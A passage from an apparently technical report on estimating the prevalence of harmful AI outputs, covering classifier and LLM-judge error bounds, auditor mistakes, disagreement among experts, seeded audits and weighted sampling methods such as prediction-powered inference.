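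A developer who stores only the number of votes to flag each output can tell when the models were unanimous, but not which ones flagged the output when they disagreed. The developer therefore can't calculate a separate range for each model or use events such as agreement between two trusted models out of three. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each labelled 1,000 text responses, 65% of which experts had labelled as toxic. GPT-4 caught 79.5% of the toxic responses, GPT-4 Turbo 66.2% and Claude-2 34.5%, while all three had a specificity of about 85% to 87%. The two GPT models flagged a response that Claude-2 passed in 25% of cases, and GPT-4 alone passed a response in 1%, but both patterns count as two votes.

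| Stored for each response | Range using the measured error rates | Range using cautious limits |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's label | 49.7% to 70.7% | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Number of votes | 34.8% to 73.1% | 30.8% to 78.8% |

With named labels, the range comes entirely from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models. With vote counts, the formula can use only the models' average flag rate and average error rates. This combines GPT-4's labels with less accurate ones, so the range is nearly twice as wide (38 points instead of 21). The cautious limits in the last column allow for sampling error in the error rates, which widens the named-label range to 28 points. On another 28,194 responses with only vote counts available, the range was 55.4% to 100%.

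All the ranges for the 1,000 responses contain the experts' 65%. The explicit three-rater solution, which assumes independent errors, gives 51% on the same labels and puts GPT-4's sensitivity at 97%. The models often missed the same toxic responses, with 14% of these getting no votes, compared with the 4.5% that independent errors would produce. But 51% is also inside the named-label range, so the mistake could not have been detected from that range alone.

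These ranges are likely to be less informative when harm is rare. If GPT-4 had the same error rates on traffic where 0.1% of outputs were harmful, it would flag 13% of outputs, and the cautious limits would give a range from 0 to 17%.

Counting is reasonable when one model answers the same question several times, because the answers are interchangeable. Even then, the developer should keep the full distribution of counts as well as the average. In a simulation with five answers per item, a true prevalence of 65%, and a and b both at 70%, the average alone put prevalence between 38% and 81%, and the distribution narrowed this to between 48% and 78%. The distribution limits how many items can be positive, because positive items must average at least 3.5 votes out of five and only a limited number of items have enough votes to keep the average that high.

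### Limiting the dependence

Another way to get a range is to limit how far the errors may depart from independence. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes the general idea, which it credits to Manski and Pepper, of replacing an assumption that two quantities are equal with a limit on how far apart they may be. Researchers often call such assumptions "approximations" without saying how close the approximation is, which they must do to set a limit.

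Ameur and colleagues apply this to three judges. If errors are independent, the prevalence and the judges' error rates determine the three covariances and the third moment used earlier to solve for three raters. The developer chooses a limit Γ (gamma) and keeps every prevalence for which some set of error rates predicts all four quantities to within Γ. In a simulated example with a true prevalence of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%. Setting Γ to match the dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and halving Γ gave 45.7% to 54.7%.

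The range widens very quickly when harm is rare. Suppose three classifiers with the running example's error rates label the traffic, and the observed moments are exactly what independence predicts. Each covariance is then about 0.0008.

| Limit Γ | Correlation between false alarms that would add this much covariance | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.07% to 0.19% |
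| 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.04% to 1.7% |
| 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0% to 100% |

When Γ is at least as large as the covariances, shared errors could explain all the agreement between raters, and their labels might carry no information about harm. The last row repeats the non-identification proof. Hossain and colleagues point out that language-model judges share training data and model families, so a developer would need good evidence to justify even the third row.

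We can't get that evidence from the votes, because dependent errors and real harm both make votes covary. Ameur and colleagues want Γ to come from human labels, tests on altered inputs, or a range fixed in advance. Without such a basis, they recommend reporting the estimate that assumes independence, with a curve showing how the range grows with Γ, and drawing no conclusion about which system is better. In medicine, knowledge of how tests work can help, and Okkaoglu and colleagues would ideally use it to specify in advance which tests are dependent. This is harder with language models, because knowing that they share training doesn't tell us which harmless texts will mislead several of them at once.

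Human labels could show that Γ is small, but people would have to label about 38,000 random harmless outputs to measure the covariance between two classifiers' false alarms to within 0.0001. Labeling 25,000 random outputs would be enough to give a useful estimate of the prevalence with no classifier at all. Labeling only the outputs that two classifiers both flagged would take much less work, but those labels already limit the prevalence directly, through the event bounds.

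### Are such ranges too wide to use?

In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for surveys in which some people don't answer, but in 1977 Cochran judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski (2026) recounts this objection in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* and defends wide ranges with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. He calls exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". Comparing a wide range with a narrow one shows how much of the narrow range's precision comes from its assumptions.

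Early estimates of COVID-19 infections show that a wide range can be of little use for planning but still rule out some claims. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) combined test counts with weak assumptions and concluded that between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois had been infected by 6 April 2020. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used the same data but assumed that the tests caught 70% to 95% of infections, which lowered the upper limit to 27.9%. Stoye's range for Italy on 24 April was still wide, from 0.3% to 16.9%, but even the upper end implied that at least 0.26% of infected people had died. That was enough to contradict speculation that the disease was no deadlier than flu.

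Whether a range is useful therefore depends on the question. The range from 0 to 1.56% in the running example would refute a claim that 2% of responses are harmful. It can't show whether a safety measure halved the rate of harmful responses or whether one model is safer than another. Reporting the midpoint doesn't solve this, since the midpoint here is 0.78%, nearly eight times the true rate. When Ameur and colleagues ranked simulated systems by the midpoints of their ranges, they never got the whole order right in 1,000 attempts.

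Manski's argument is stronger when harm is rare. As the look-alike example showed, assuming independent errors can give a narrow interval around a wrong number. This is worse than a wide range because a developer is more likely to act on a narrow interval. But Cochran was right that a range can be too wide to act on, in which case the developer needs better evidence.

### The evidence that narrows the range most

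The table starts again from a sensitivity of at least 70%, a specificity of at least 98.5% and a flag rate of 1.089%, then adds one piece of evidence at a time. It assumes the flag rate is known exactly.

| Added evidence | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.56% |
| Sensitivity is at least 90% | 0% to 1.21% |
| False-positive rate is at most 1.0% | 0.09% to 1.56% |
| False-positive rate is between 0.95% and 1.05% | 0.04% to 0.20% |
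| Between 6.7% and 10.2% of flags are correct | 0.07% to 0.16% |

The last row is the narrowest, and it is also cheap. If people read 1,000 flagged responses chosen at random and find 83 harmful, the 95% interval for the precision is about 6.7% to 10.2%. The share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged equals θ × sensitivity, and it also equals precision × p. So

θ = precision × p / sensitivity

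With a sensitivity between 70% and 100%, this gives 0.07% to 0.16%. The row above it would take about 150,000 labels on random harmless responses.

Reading flagged responses is efficient because the developer already knows how many there are, and most are false alarms. The 1,000 readings put the false-positive rate between about 0.98% and 1.02%. Measuring it that precisely from random harmless responses would require labeling about a million of them.

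The developer has to measure precision on the same traffic whose harm rate they want to know. Stoye objects to assuming a predictive value (the share of positive or negative results that are right) because doing so also assumes something about prevalence. The infection study had assumed that at most 90% of negative results were correct, which implies that at least 10% of the people who tested negative were infected, even if nobody tested positive. Similarly, a developer who assumed that half of all flags were correct would conclude that at least 0.54% of responses are harmful, more than five times the true rate.

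Even a perfect measurement of precision doesn't show how much harm the classifier missed. If the developer could show only that the sensitivity is at least 10%, the upper limit would rise from 0.16% to 1.1%. To get a better limit, the developer would have to find harmful responses among the unflagged ones, of which only about one in 9,900 is harmful.

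## What can human audits establish when the auditors can be wrong?

Auditors can measure a classifier's precision and false-positive rate with little work by reading outputs it flagged, but they can find its misses only by reading outputs it didn't flag. Auditors' mistakes affect these two audits differently, so it is easiest to assume at first that auditors are always right.

### Reading what the classifier flagged

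Outputs that are both flagged and harmless make up p × (1 − precision) of all traffic, and harmless outputs make up 1 − θ of it. The false-positive rate is the first share divided by the second:

f = p × (1 − precision) / (1 − θ)

The developer knows the flag rate p and gets the precision from the audit. The prevalence θ is still unknown, but when harm is rare it hardly matters, because 1 − θ is close to one anyway. In the running example, p is 1.089% and the audit finds a precision of 8.3%. Here is what that implies for different prevalences:

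| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true) | 1.00% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 1.8% |

All three rows predict the same flags and the same audit result, so the audit nearly determines the false-positive rate but barely constrains the sensitivity. Even before the audit, the false-positive rate can't exceed p / (1 − θ), which is 1.09% at the true prevalence, because at worst every flag is false.

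An audit of current flags also accounts for changes in harmless traffic. In the earlier example, where look-alikes rose from 4% to 6% of harmless responses, the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old false-positive rate estimated a fivefold rise in harm. After the change, the classifier raised 14,766 flags, of which 900 were correct, as before. People reading a random sample of these flags would find a precision of about 6.1%. Since 1.477% of traffic was flagged, correctly flagged harm would come to 0.09% of traffic, the same as before the change.

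Sometimes such an audit shows that almost all the counted messages are false positives. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find abusive messages to chatbots, then had a language model check up to 80 flagged messages in most categories. The model judged only 1.3% of the checked flags in the hate category correct, and the paper left that category out of its interpretation. In a sample of that size, 1.3% is one message, which the model could have misjudged, so the true rate could be zero.

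Auditors can also compare two classifiers on the same traffic by reading only the items each one flags. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its classifier for images of child sexual abuse would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1.9, which fits the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both classifiers miss, which could be most of them.

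OpenAI has said that its human experts review for this kind of abuse only when a classifier flags something. This makes sense for enforcement. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that viewing large amounts of traumatic material puts investigators' mental health at risk, and reading random traffic would mostly waste their time. But this review can't measure what the classifier misses.

### Reading what the classifier passed

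Suppose that people read 3,000 random unflagged responses and find nothing harmful. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, of the unflagged traffic is harmful. That limit still allows about 990 missed harmful responses, nearly as many as the total number of harmful responses in the example. Given the 900 that the classifier caught, the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.19%, and the sensitivity could be anywhere above 48%.

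A sample with no harmful responses is also the most likely result. Only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged responses are harmful, so about 74% of samples of this size contain none. If a sample contained one, the developer would estimate that the classifier missed about 330 harmful responses, more than three times the true number. The next section covers ways of choosing unflagged responses that can work better than random sampling.

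### What auditors' mistakes do to each estimate

Now suppose that the auditors call 5% of the false flags harmful and 10% of the correct flags harmless. The last column of the table shows a worse case, in which the content that misled the classifier also misleads the auditors, who call half of the false flags harmful.

| | Auditors always right | Auditors endorse 5% of false flags | Auditors endorse 50% of false flags |
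|---|---|---|---|
| Flags called harmful | 900 | 1,310 | 5,805 |
| Estimated precision | 8.3% | 12.0% | 53.3% |
| Estimated share of traffic that is flagged and harmful | 0.09% | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 1.00% | 0.96% | 0.51% |

In the middle column, the estimated false-positive rate barely changes, while the estimated amount of flagged harm rises by almost half, because the two estimates start from very different totals. Every 100 false flags that auditors wrongly endorse are only 1% of all false flags, but they equal 11% of the real harm that the classifier caught.

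The 0.96% figure is not good enough for every purpose. If the developer uses it in the Rogan-Gladen correction with the true sensitivity of 90%, the estimated prevalence is 0.15%, which is 50% higher than the true prevalence.

The last column is more dangerous because nothing in it looks wrong. The classifier's false-positive rate appears to be half its real value, and its precision appears to be 53%. If auditors then read the unflagged traffic without mistakes and found the 100 missed responses, the classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 98%. A developer would be pleased with all three figures, but the estimated prevalence of 0.59% would be nearly six times too high.

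Among unflagged outputs, much smaller auditor error rates distort the estimates. If auditors call one harmless output in a thousand harmful, their errors project to 989 extra "harmful" outputs across the unflagged traffic. This doubles the apparent prevalence to 0.2% and halves the apparent sensitivity to 45%. The auditors' false alarms would outnumber the harmful outputs the classifier missed unless auditors wrongly called no more than about one harmless output in 10,000 harmful.

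Specialists can correct the first reader's false alarms by rechecking the outputs that reader called harmful. A sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs would produce about three wrong verdicts of "harmful", few enough to re-examine very carefully. The specialists should receive the outputs to recheck mixed in with other material, so that they don't know what the first reader decided. However, rechecking can't recover harmful outputs that the first reader passed.

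### How often do people disagree about harm?

If every output has one right label, then at least one auditor is wrong whenever two auditors label an output differently. Their error rates therefore add up to at least their rate of disagreement, and their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Agreement sets no upper limit on their error rates, because both can be wrong about the same output.

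*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, which tested classifiers on prompts and responses, reports that two people gave the same label to 92.57% of the prompt-response pairs they both read. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. The published figures fit a sample of 1,050 pairs, of which both people marked 93, only the first marked 68, and only the second marked 10. The harm rate in the sample is therefore 15.3% or 9.8%, depending on who read it. A language-model judge marked 163 pairs, so a developer who had hired only one of these people would have found the judge's count either almost exactly right or more than half too high, depending on which person they hired.

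In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people re-read 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled unsafe and 76 that it had labelled safe. They called 5, 7 and 15 of the unsafe-labelled responses safe, which puts the judge's precision at 93%, 91% or 80%, depending on the reader. The paper takes this as a sign that the judge is too strict, but some of the readers may instead have been too lenient, and the counts alone can't show which. Of the safe-labelled responses, the readers called 1, 0 and 3 unsafe. These samples are too small to show whether a reader's false-alarm rate is close to one in a thousand.

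Percentages of agreement are hard to interpret when harm is rare. Two auditors might each catch 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly call 0.1% of harmless ones harmful, and err independently. On random traffic from the running example, they would agree 99.8% of the time, yet slightly more than half of the outputs each one called harmful would be harmless. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For these two auditors, kappa would be 0.43.

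Auditors who read flags have a harder task than people who read random text, because flagged cases are largely ones that fooled a classifier. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for borderline prompts drawn from a strong safety classifier's errors, and kappa was 0.55. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared borderline and representative outputs of AI agents that operate phones. The 95% interval for kappa was 0.57 to 0.91 on the borderline cases and 0.69 to 0.87 on the representative ones, so there was no clear difference, but with only 40 borderline cases the comparison could have missed a sizeable one.

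### Do experts agree more than lay readers?

Experts can disagree about the same response. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental distress. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If each response had one correct label, their average error rate was at least 11.5% to 14.5%.

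Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement among psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 responses from four language models on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote each response. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. Reliability was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

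Those numbers probably make the harm ratings look less reliable than they were. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and when ratings bunch at one end of a scale, there is little variation between responses for raters to agree about. The paper gives contradictory descriptions of which end of the harm scales means more harm, so it is unclear whether this psychiatrist saw the most harm or the least. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, however, the disagreement was large and systematic. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

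Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because either was careless. An average of their ratings therefore matches neither standard, and hiring more psychiatrists would only move the average towards whichever view was more common among them.

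Disagreement was also greater on responses that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than on responses about ADHD (0.46), and GPT-5's responses drew the most disagreement about boundaries. Auditors' error rates, like a classifier's, may therefore differ between models.

None of this directly compares experts with lay readers. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert labels often failed to settle disagreements among crowdworkers, and other research in which raters' demographics predicted their safety labels. Expertise probably helps auditors avoid mistakes about technical facts, but not mistakes about how much detail a policy should allow. For example, a chemist can tell whether a described reaction would work, while a lay reader has to guess from how technical the text sounds.

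Language models can also be wrong when they replace human auditors. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models disagreed on the labels for 10% to 20% of examples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. It cites earlier findings that people disagree even more. But language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so they can agree more often than people do without being more accurate.

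### When an output has no single right label

So far we have treated every output as either harmful or harmless. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine cases where the rating criteria allow several valid interpretations. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a reader who finds both defensible still has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice, and prove that you can't tell from such answers how many readers found both options reasonable, even if the readers make no mistakes. They propose adding an option such as "maybe" for those cases.

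In their simulations, a single reader's forced choice gave a different result from asking the whole population of readers in 30% of cases. The simulated items had random patterns of opinion, which makes them far more contentious than ordinary traffic, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical. They also found that forced choices underestimate prevalence. This is true if an output counts as toxic whenever enough readers find the label reasonable, but not if it counts only when enough readers would choose "toxic" over "not toxic", because that is what forced choices measure.

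Recording the doubtful cases separately lets a developer show how much the estimate depends on them. Suppose auditors in the running example read 1,000 flags and call 80 harmful, 40 arguable and 880 harmless. The share of traffic that is flagged and harmful is 0.087% if none of the arguable cases count as harmful and 0.131% if all of them do. Reading another 10,000 flags would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow that gap.

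*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the general reason. The instruction to label a comment as toxic or safe doesn't settle whether a sarcastic "brilliant move, genius" counts as an attack. Suppose that the right label for a share D of comments depends on which of two readings of the instruction its writer intended, and that the available labels don't reveal which. Any labelling rule will be wrong about each of those comments under one reading or the other, so under the less favourable reading it is wrong on at least D/2 of all comments, however many labels it has learned from.

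The error in a prevalence estimate can be larger than this, because the two readings can differ by as much as D. If 0.1% of traffic were ambiguous and the stricter reading counted all of it, the harm rate in the running example would double. Anahtarci measured ambiguity in a small language model, not in people. One wording of the prompt produced measurable ambiguity and a paraphrase produced none, which suggests that rewriting an instruction can reduce ambiguity.

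### What should count as the truth?

An auditor can only be wrong relative to some standard, such as a ruling by whoever owns the company's policy. A ruling makes labels consistent, which is most of what a developer needs to compare the same model before and after a change. A one-sentence ruling could also have settled the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers, because a company that counts violations of its own rules only has to decide what the rule is. Jafari and colleagues call that dispute irreducible, and it may be if the question is what counts as good psychiatry. But when rulings are the standard, the harm rate changes whenever the rule does, and two companies with different rules can't compare their rates.

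An expert panel's verdict has more authority outside the company. It is most convincing on factual questions, such as whether a piece of code would work as described in the response. When the panel must judge which standard to apply, the majority verdict depends on who is on the panel.

People ultimately care whether the output would help someone do harm. Instructions that don't work may break the policy and still be useless to a criminal, while a dull paragraph could matter a great deal if it removes the one obstacle in a criminal's way. Auditors can check this standard least often because they rarely learn what the user did next, but they can sometimes test part of it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* gave its reviewers a separate label for phone agents' actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target, unless the action did something unsafe anyway. This way, an agent that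 fails to carry out a harmful request through incompetence doesn't count as safe.

So far, "harmful output" has meant real help with misuse as the written policy defines it. This definition combines a question of fact with a question of policy, and it makes sense to let different people answer them. Specialists can decide whether the help is real, and the policy's owner can decide whether the policy forbids it. The developer can publish both the rule and the number of arguable cases.

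Audits without a stated standard may not estimate the same thing. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early user of OpenAI's image classifier, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures shouldn't be treated as precisions of 72% and 25%, because a reviewer's confirmation and a ban are different standards, and invideo AI's figure may not be limited to high-confidence flags.

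Overlapping categories cause a similar problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted reports of security incidents by type, and its classifier's precision ranged from 13% to 93% across the types. A deepfake that gets past a content filter could reasonably belong to any of three types. Some of the classifier's "errors" are therefore disagreements about which type a case belongs to, and they would disappear from a total that counted all types of harm together.

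### Making auditors' mistakes less like the classifier's

Auditors who see the classifier's label may defer to it. The usual protection is blind labelling, in which auditors record their own judgement before they see the classifier's label. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* went further and hid the model's identity, the reference labels, the automated scores and the other reader's answers. It also let readers mark a case as ambiguous and sent uncertain cases to a third expert.

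Hiding the classifier's flags from auditors achieves little if every output in the sample was flagged, because the auditors soon work out why they are reading them. Mixing in unflagged outputs solves this, and auditors have to read those anyway. It also helps to have a second person read at least part of the sample. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) audited a language model's labels on 650 exchanges between users and assistants, using one auditor who couldn't see the labels. The paper acknowledges that it therefore can't establish whether another person would have judged the exchanges the same way.

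Hiding the classifier's label from auditors removes the pressure to agree with it, but they can still misread the same text in the same way. Evidence the classifier didn't have helps with this. An auditor can run the code, read the rest of the conversation, or look at the account's other requests. For example, advice on scanning a network looks less suspicious when the same customer has spent the week patching its own servers. Extra evidence can also mislead, since a criminal can open an account in a security firm's name, but those mistakes will have less to do with the words that triggered the classifier. Specialists help for a similar reason, because they can judge whether the content works, while lay readers, and possibly the classifier, rely mostly on surface features.

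To find out how often auditors are still wrong, a developer can slip in *seeded* items, outputs whose right label is already known. Let s_H be the share of harmful seeds that auditors call harmful, f_H the share of harmless seeds that they call harmful, and q the share of real flags that they call harmful. The Rogan-Gladen formula then applies to the auditors themselves:

precision = (q − f_H) / (s_H − f_H)

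This gives the correct answer in both the middle column of the earlier table, (12.0% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 8.3%, and the last column, (53.3% − 50%) / (90% − 50%) = 8.3%. But the second case requires a much more precise estimate of f_H. With 400 harmless seeds, the developer would know f_H to within about 2 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. Even if everything else were known exactly, the share of traffic that is flagged and harmful would lie between 0.07% and 0.11% in the first case and between 0 and 0.20% in the second. When auditors endorse half of the false flags, it is therefore much better to prevent their mistakes than to measure and correct for them.

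The harmless seeds also have to resemble the classifier's false alarms. If the developer seeded ordinary text, of which the auditors wrongly call only 0.1% harmful, the formula would return a precision of 59% in the last column, making the estimate slightly worse. Good seeds are outputs whose labels don't depend on someone's judgment from reading them, such as defensive advice written by a security engineer or code that someone has run. If the labels come from a panel misled by the same content, the developer will count the auditors' mistakes as correct answers.

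Harmful seeds are harder to find. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated its image classifier on past cases from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that collects reports of abuse. Investigated cases have unusually reliable labels, but they include only harm that somebody noticed. Testers can partly make up for this by writing harmful responses disguised as ordinary text. If auditors recognised only half of these, and the harm the classifier missed was equally well disguised, finding no harm in 3,000 unflagged outputs would mean that up to 0.2% of unflagged outputs could be harmful, compared with 0.1% if auditors recognised all harm.

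## How should audits be drawn and combined with the classifier?

A developer doesn't need to model the classifier's errors if it randomly selects outputs for people to read and knows each output's probability of being selected. If that probability is 1 in 100 for each unflagged response, every harmful one that people find represents about 100 harmful unflagged responses in the traffic. The developer can still use the classifier to decide which outputs to sample more often, but the estimate doesn't depend on the classifier being right.

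### Weighting what people find

For output i, let hᵢ be 1 if an auditor would call it harmful and 0 otherwise. Let φᵢ be the probability that someone reads it, and let Rᵢ be 1 if someone does and 0 if nobody does. Finally, let gᵢ be any guess at hᵢ, for example one based on the classifier's label. The estimated prevalence is the average, over all outputs, of

gᵢ + (Rᵢ / φᵢ) × (hᵢ − gᵢ)

Statisticians call this *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. Dividing by φᵢ gives more weight to outputs that auditors are less likely to read, and the guess is the augmentation. Ameur and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased. Rᵢ equals 1 with probability φᵢ, so Rᵢ / φᵢ averages 1 and the expression averages gᵢ + hᵢ − gᵢ, which is hᵢ. Because the guess cancels, the estimate matches the auditors' label on average, even if the classifier is useless or systematically wrong.

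The proof assumes that every φᵢ is known and above zero. It also assumes that the guess for an output doesn't use that output's own human label, so a developer who learns the guesses from audited data has to learn each one from other outputs.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), is the simplest case. Every output is equally likely to be audited, and the guess is the classifier's own label. The estimate is the flag rate minus the average amount by which the classifier's labels exceed the human labels in the audited sample.

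In the running example, suppose people read each flagged response with probability 1 in 10 and each unflagged response with probability 1 in 100, and the audit turns out exactly as expected. They read 1,089 flagged responses and call 90 harmful, and they read 9,891 unflagged responses and call 1 harmful. If the guess for unflagged responses is zero, the one harmful response found among them counts as 100. Here are three different guesses for flagged responses.

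| Guess for each flagged response | Sum of the guesses | Correction from the audit | Flagged harm | Estimated prevalence | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +900 | 900 | 0.10% | 0.013 |
| 8.3% (the precision) | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0.10% | 0.013 |
| 100% (the classifier's label) | 10,890 | −9,990 | 900 | 0.10% | 0.032 |

All three are unbiased, but using the classifier's labels unadjusted more than doubles the standard error. With a false-positive rate of 1%, "harmful" is a very poor guess for a flagged response, and the audit has to correct the resulting errors.

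Reading the same number of responses chosen completely at random would give a standard error of 0.030 points. Random sampling would need about 55,000 readings, instead of 10,980, to reduce the standard error to 0.013 points.

### Where people should read

If q is the share of harmful outputs in a group, the standard deviation of the labels there is √(q(1 − q)). For a fixed number of readings, the variance of the estimate is lowest when each group's reading rate is proportional to its standard deviation, a rule known as *Neyman allocation*. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.275 among flagged responses and 0.010 among unflagged ones, so people should read flagged responses at 27 times the rate of unflagged ones. With 10,980 readings, they would read 23% of the flagged responses and 0.85% of the others. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.013 with the round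 numbers above to 0.012.

By this formula, reaching a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 4,200 readings, compared with 25,000 under simple random sampling. The size of the reduction depends mainly on the classifier's sensitivity. If the classifier caught only half of the harm, the reduction would be a factor of 1.7 instead of 6, because people would have to find the other half by reading unflagged text.

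The rule has an awkward requirement, which is that the developer must already know how much harm the classifier misses. Ameur and colleagues propose a first wave of random reading to estimate this and a second wave that uses the result. Suppose that the first wave finds nothing harmful among unflagged responses, as will often happen. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule would tell people to stop reading unflagged responses altogether. No later audit could discover the mistake. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum rate:

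φ = min{1, max{φ_min, λ × standard deviation}}

where λ is whatever constant uses up the budget. The floor φ_min keeps every output readable, including the kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

In their own simulation, the two-wave rule reduced variance only slightly, from 7.7% above the best possible with uniform reading rates to 1.8% above it with 500,000 episodes. *Who Drifted* (2026), on monitoring for drift in models and judges, cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that in prediction-powered estimates of an average, sampling driven by uncertainty is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. The large saving in the running example comes from an extreme difference between two groups, which the developer can exploit with rates fixed in advance.

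Pinterest has sampled in this way every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight equal to its number of views times a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. Compared with weighting by views alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. (A language model does most of the labelling, so the weights remove the bias from sampling, not the model's own mistakes.)

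They also simulated what happens when sampling relies too heavily on the score. Using the unmodified score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly a further 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a violating item with a low score then has a tiny chance of entering the sample and a very large weight if it does. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

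### When one find decides the estimate

The single harmful response among the 9,891 unflagged ones accounts for a tenth of the estimated prevalence. By chance alone, the audit would find no harmful responses among the unflagged ones 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and more than one the rest of the time. The classifier's estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the audit found none, 90% if it found one, 82% if it found two and 75% if it found three.

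Medical researchers know this problem from screening studies, where few people with a negative test get a definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, reexamined a study of a self-test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Of 435 women, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of the examined women with a negative test turned out to be ill. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, but one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity by only three percentage points. To find 32 harmful responses that the classifier missed in the running example, people would have to read about 317,000 unflagged responses.

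This fragility isn't apparent from the usual interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and gives 0.07% to 0.13%. If the audit finds no harmful output among the unflagged responses, the interval shrinks to between 0.07% and 0.11%, so the estimate looks more certain because the audit found less harm. A better method computes an exact interval for each group at 97.5% confidence, then adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. With one harmful response found among the unflagged ones, that gives 0.07% to 0.18%.

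A second warning sign, such as a score just below the flagging threshold, a flag from a different classifier or a user's complaint, can help auditors find harmful responses that the classifier missed. Suppose such a sign picks out 2% of the unflagged responses, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed ones. If people read a random tenth of that 2%, or about 1,800 extra responses, they would expect to find 8 harmful ones, each representing 10. The estimate of missed harm would then rest on eight responses instead of one. If the sign turned out to be worthless, the developer would have wasted the extra readings, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

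Financial auditors use a similar approach. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) estimates what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misstated, using predictions of the errors to guide the sampling. The method stops relying on predictions that turn out to be unrelated to the errors.

### How many labels can a classifier save?

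With completely random reading, very few. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge's labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's label and the true one. The limit holds for every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, however many outputs the judge labels. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model succeeds. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

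This limit applies to rare harm. In a safety test, a safe response counts as a success, so the model in the running example succeeds 99.9% of the time, while the classifier is right 98.99% of the time. The limit would stop applying only if the classifier made fewer errors than there are harmful responses, which number 1,000 in a million. The classifier also reduces the number of labels needed by much less than half. With ρ² at 7%, it multiplies the effective number of labels by only 1.08.

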